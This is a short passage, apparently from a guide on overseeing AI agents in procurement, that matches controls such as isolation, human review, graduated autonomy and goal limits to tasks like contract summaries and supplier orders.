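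| Limits on goals | Lawmakers, developers or the company decide which goals are off limits | What the agent can access, and whether it stays within its mandate | Whoever gives the agent a forbidden goal or removes a limit | People split up forbidden goals, or the limits block valuable work |

**Summarising one contract** suits technical checks, because isolating the agent prevents almost any direct harm.

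**Comparing suppliers and drafting an order** suits human review, because the buyer has only one decision to make.

Oversight of a project to cut a factory's costs by 10% needs to vary with risk, because the project includes hundreds of routine orders and a few decisions that could stop the factory. The buyer can gradually give the agent more freedom with routine orders, where mistakes are small and evidence of the agent's reliability accumulates quickly. The buyer should keep approving new suppliers, because there will be too few of them to establish a reliable record.

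An agent told to "improve our supply chain" should have its goal limited, so that it only proposes improvements and the director chooses among them. If she picks cheaper bolts, the agent then compares suppliers, and the buyer reviews the order as usual.
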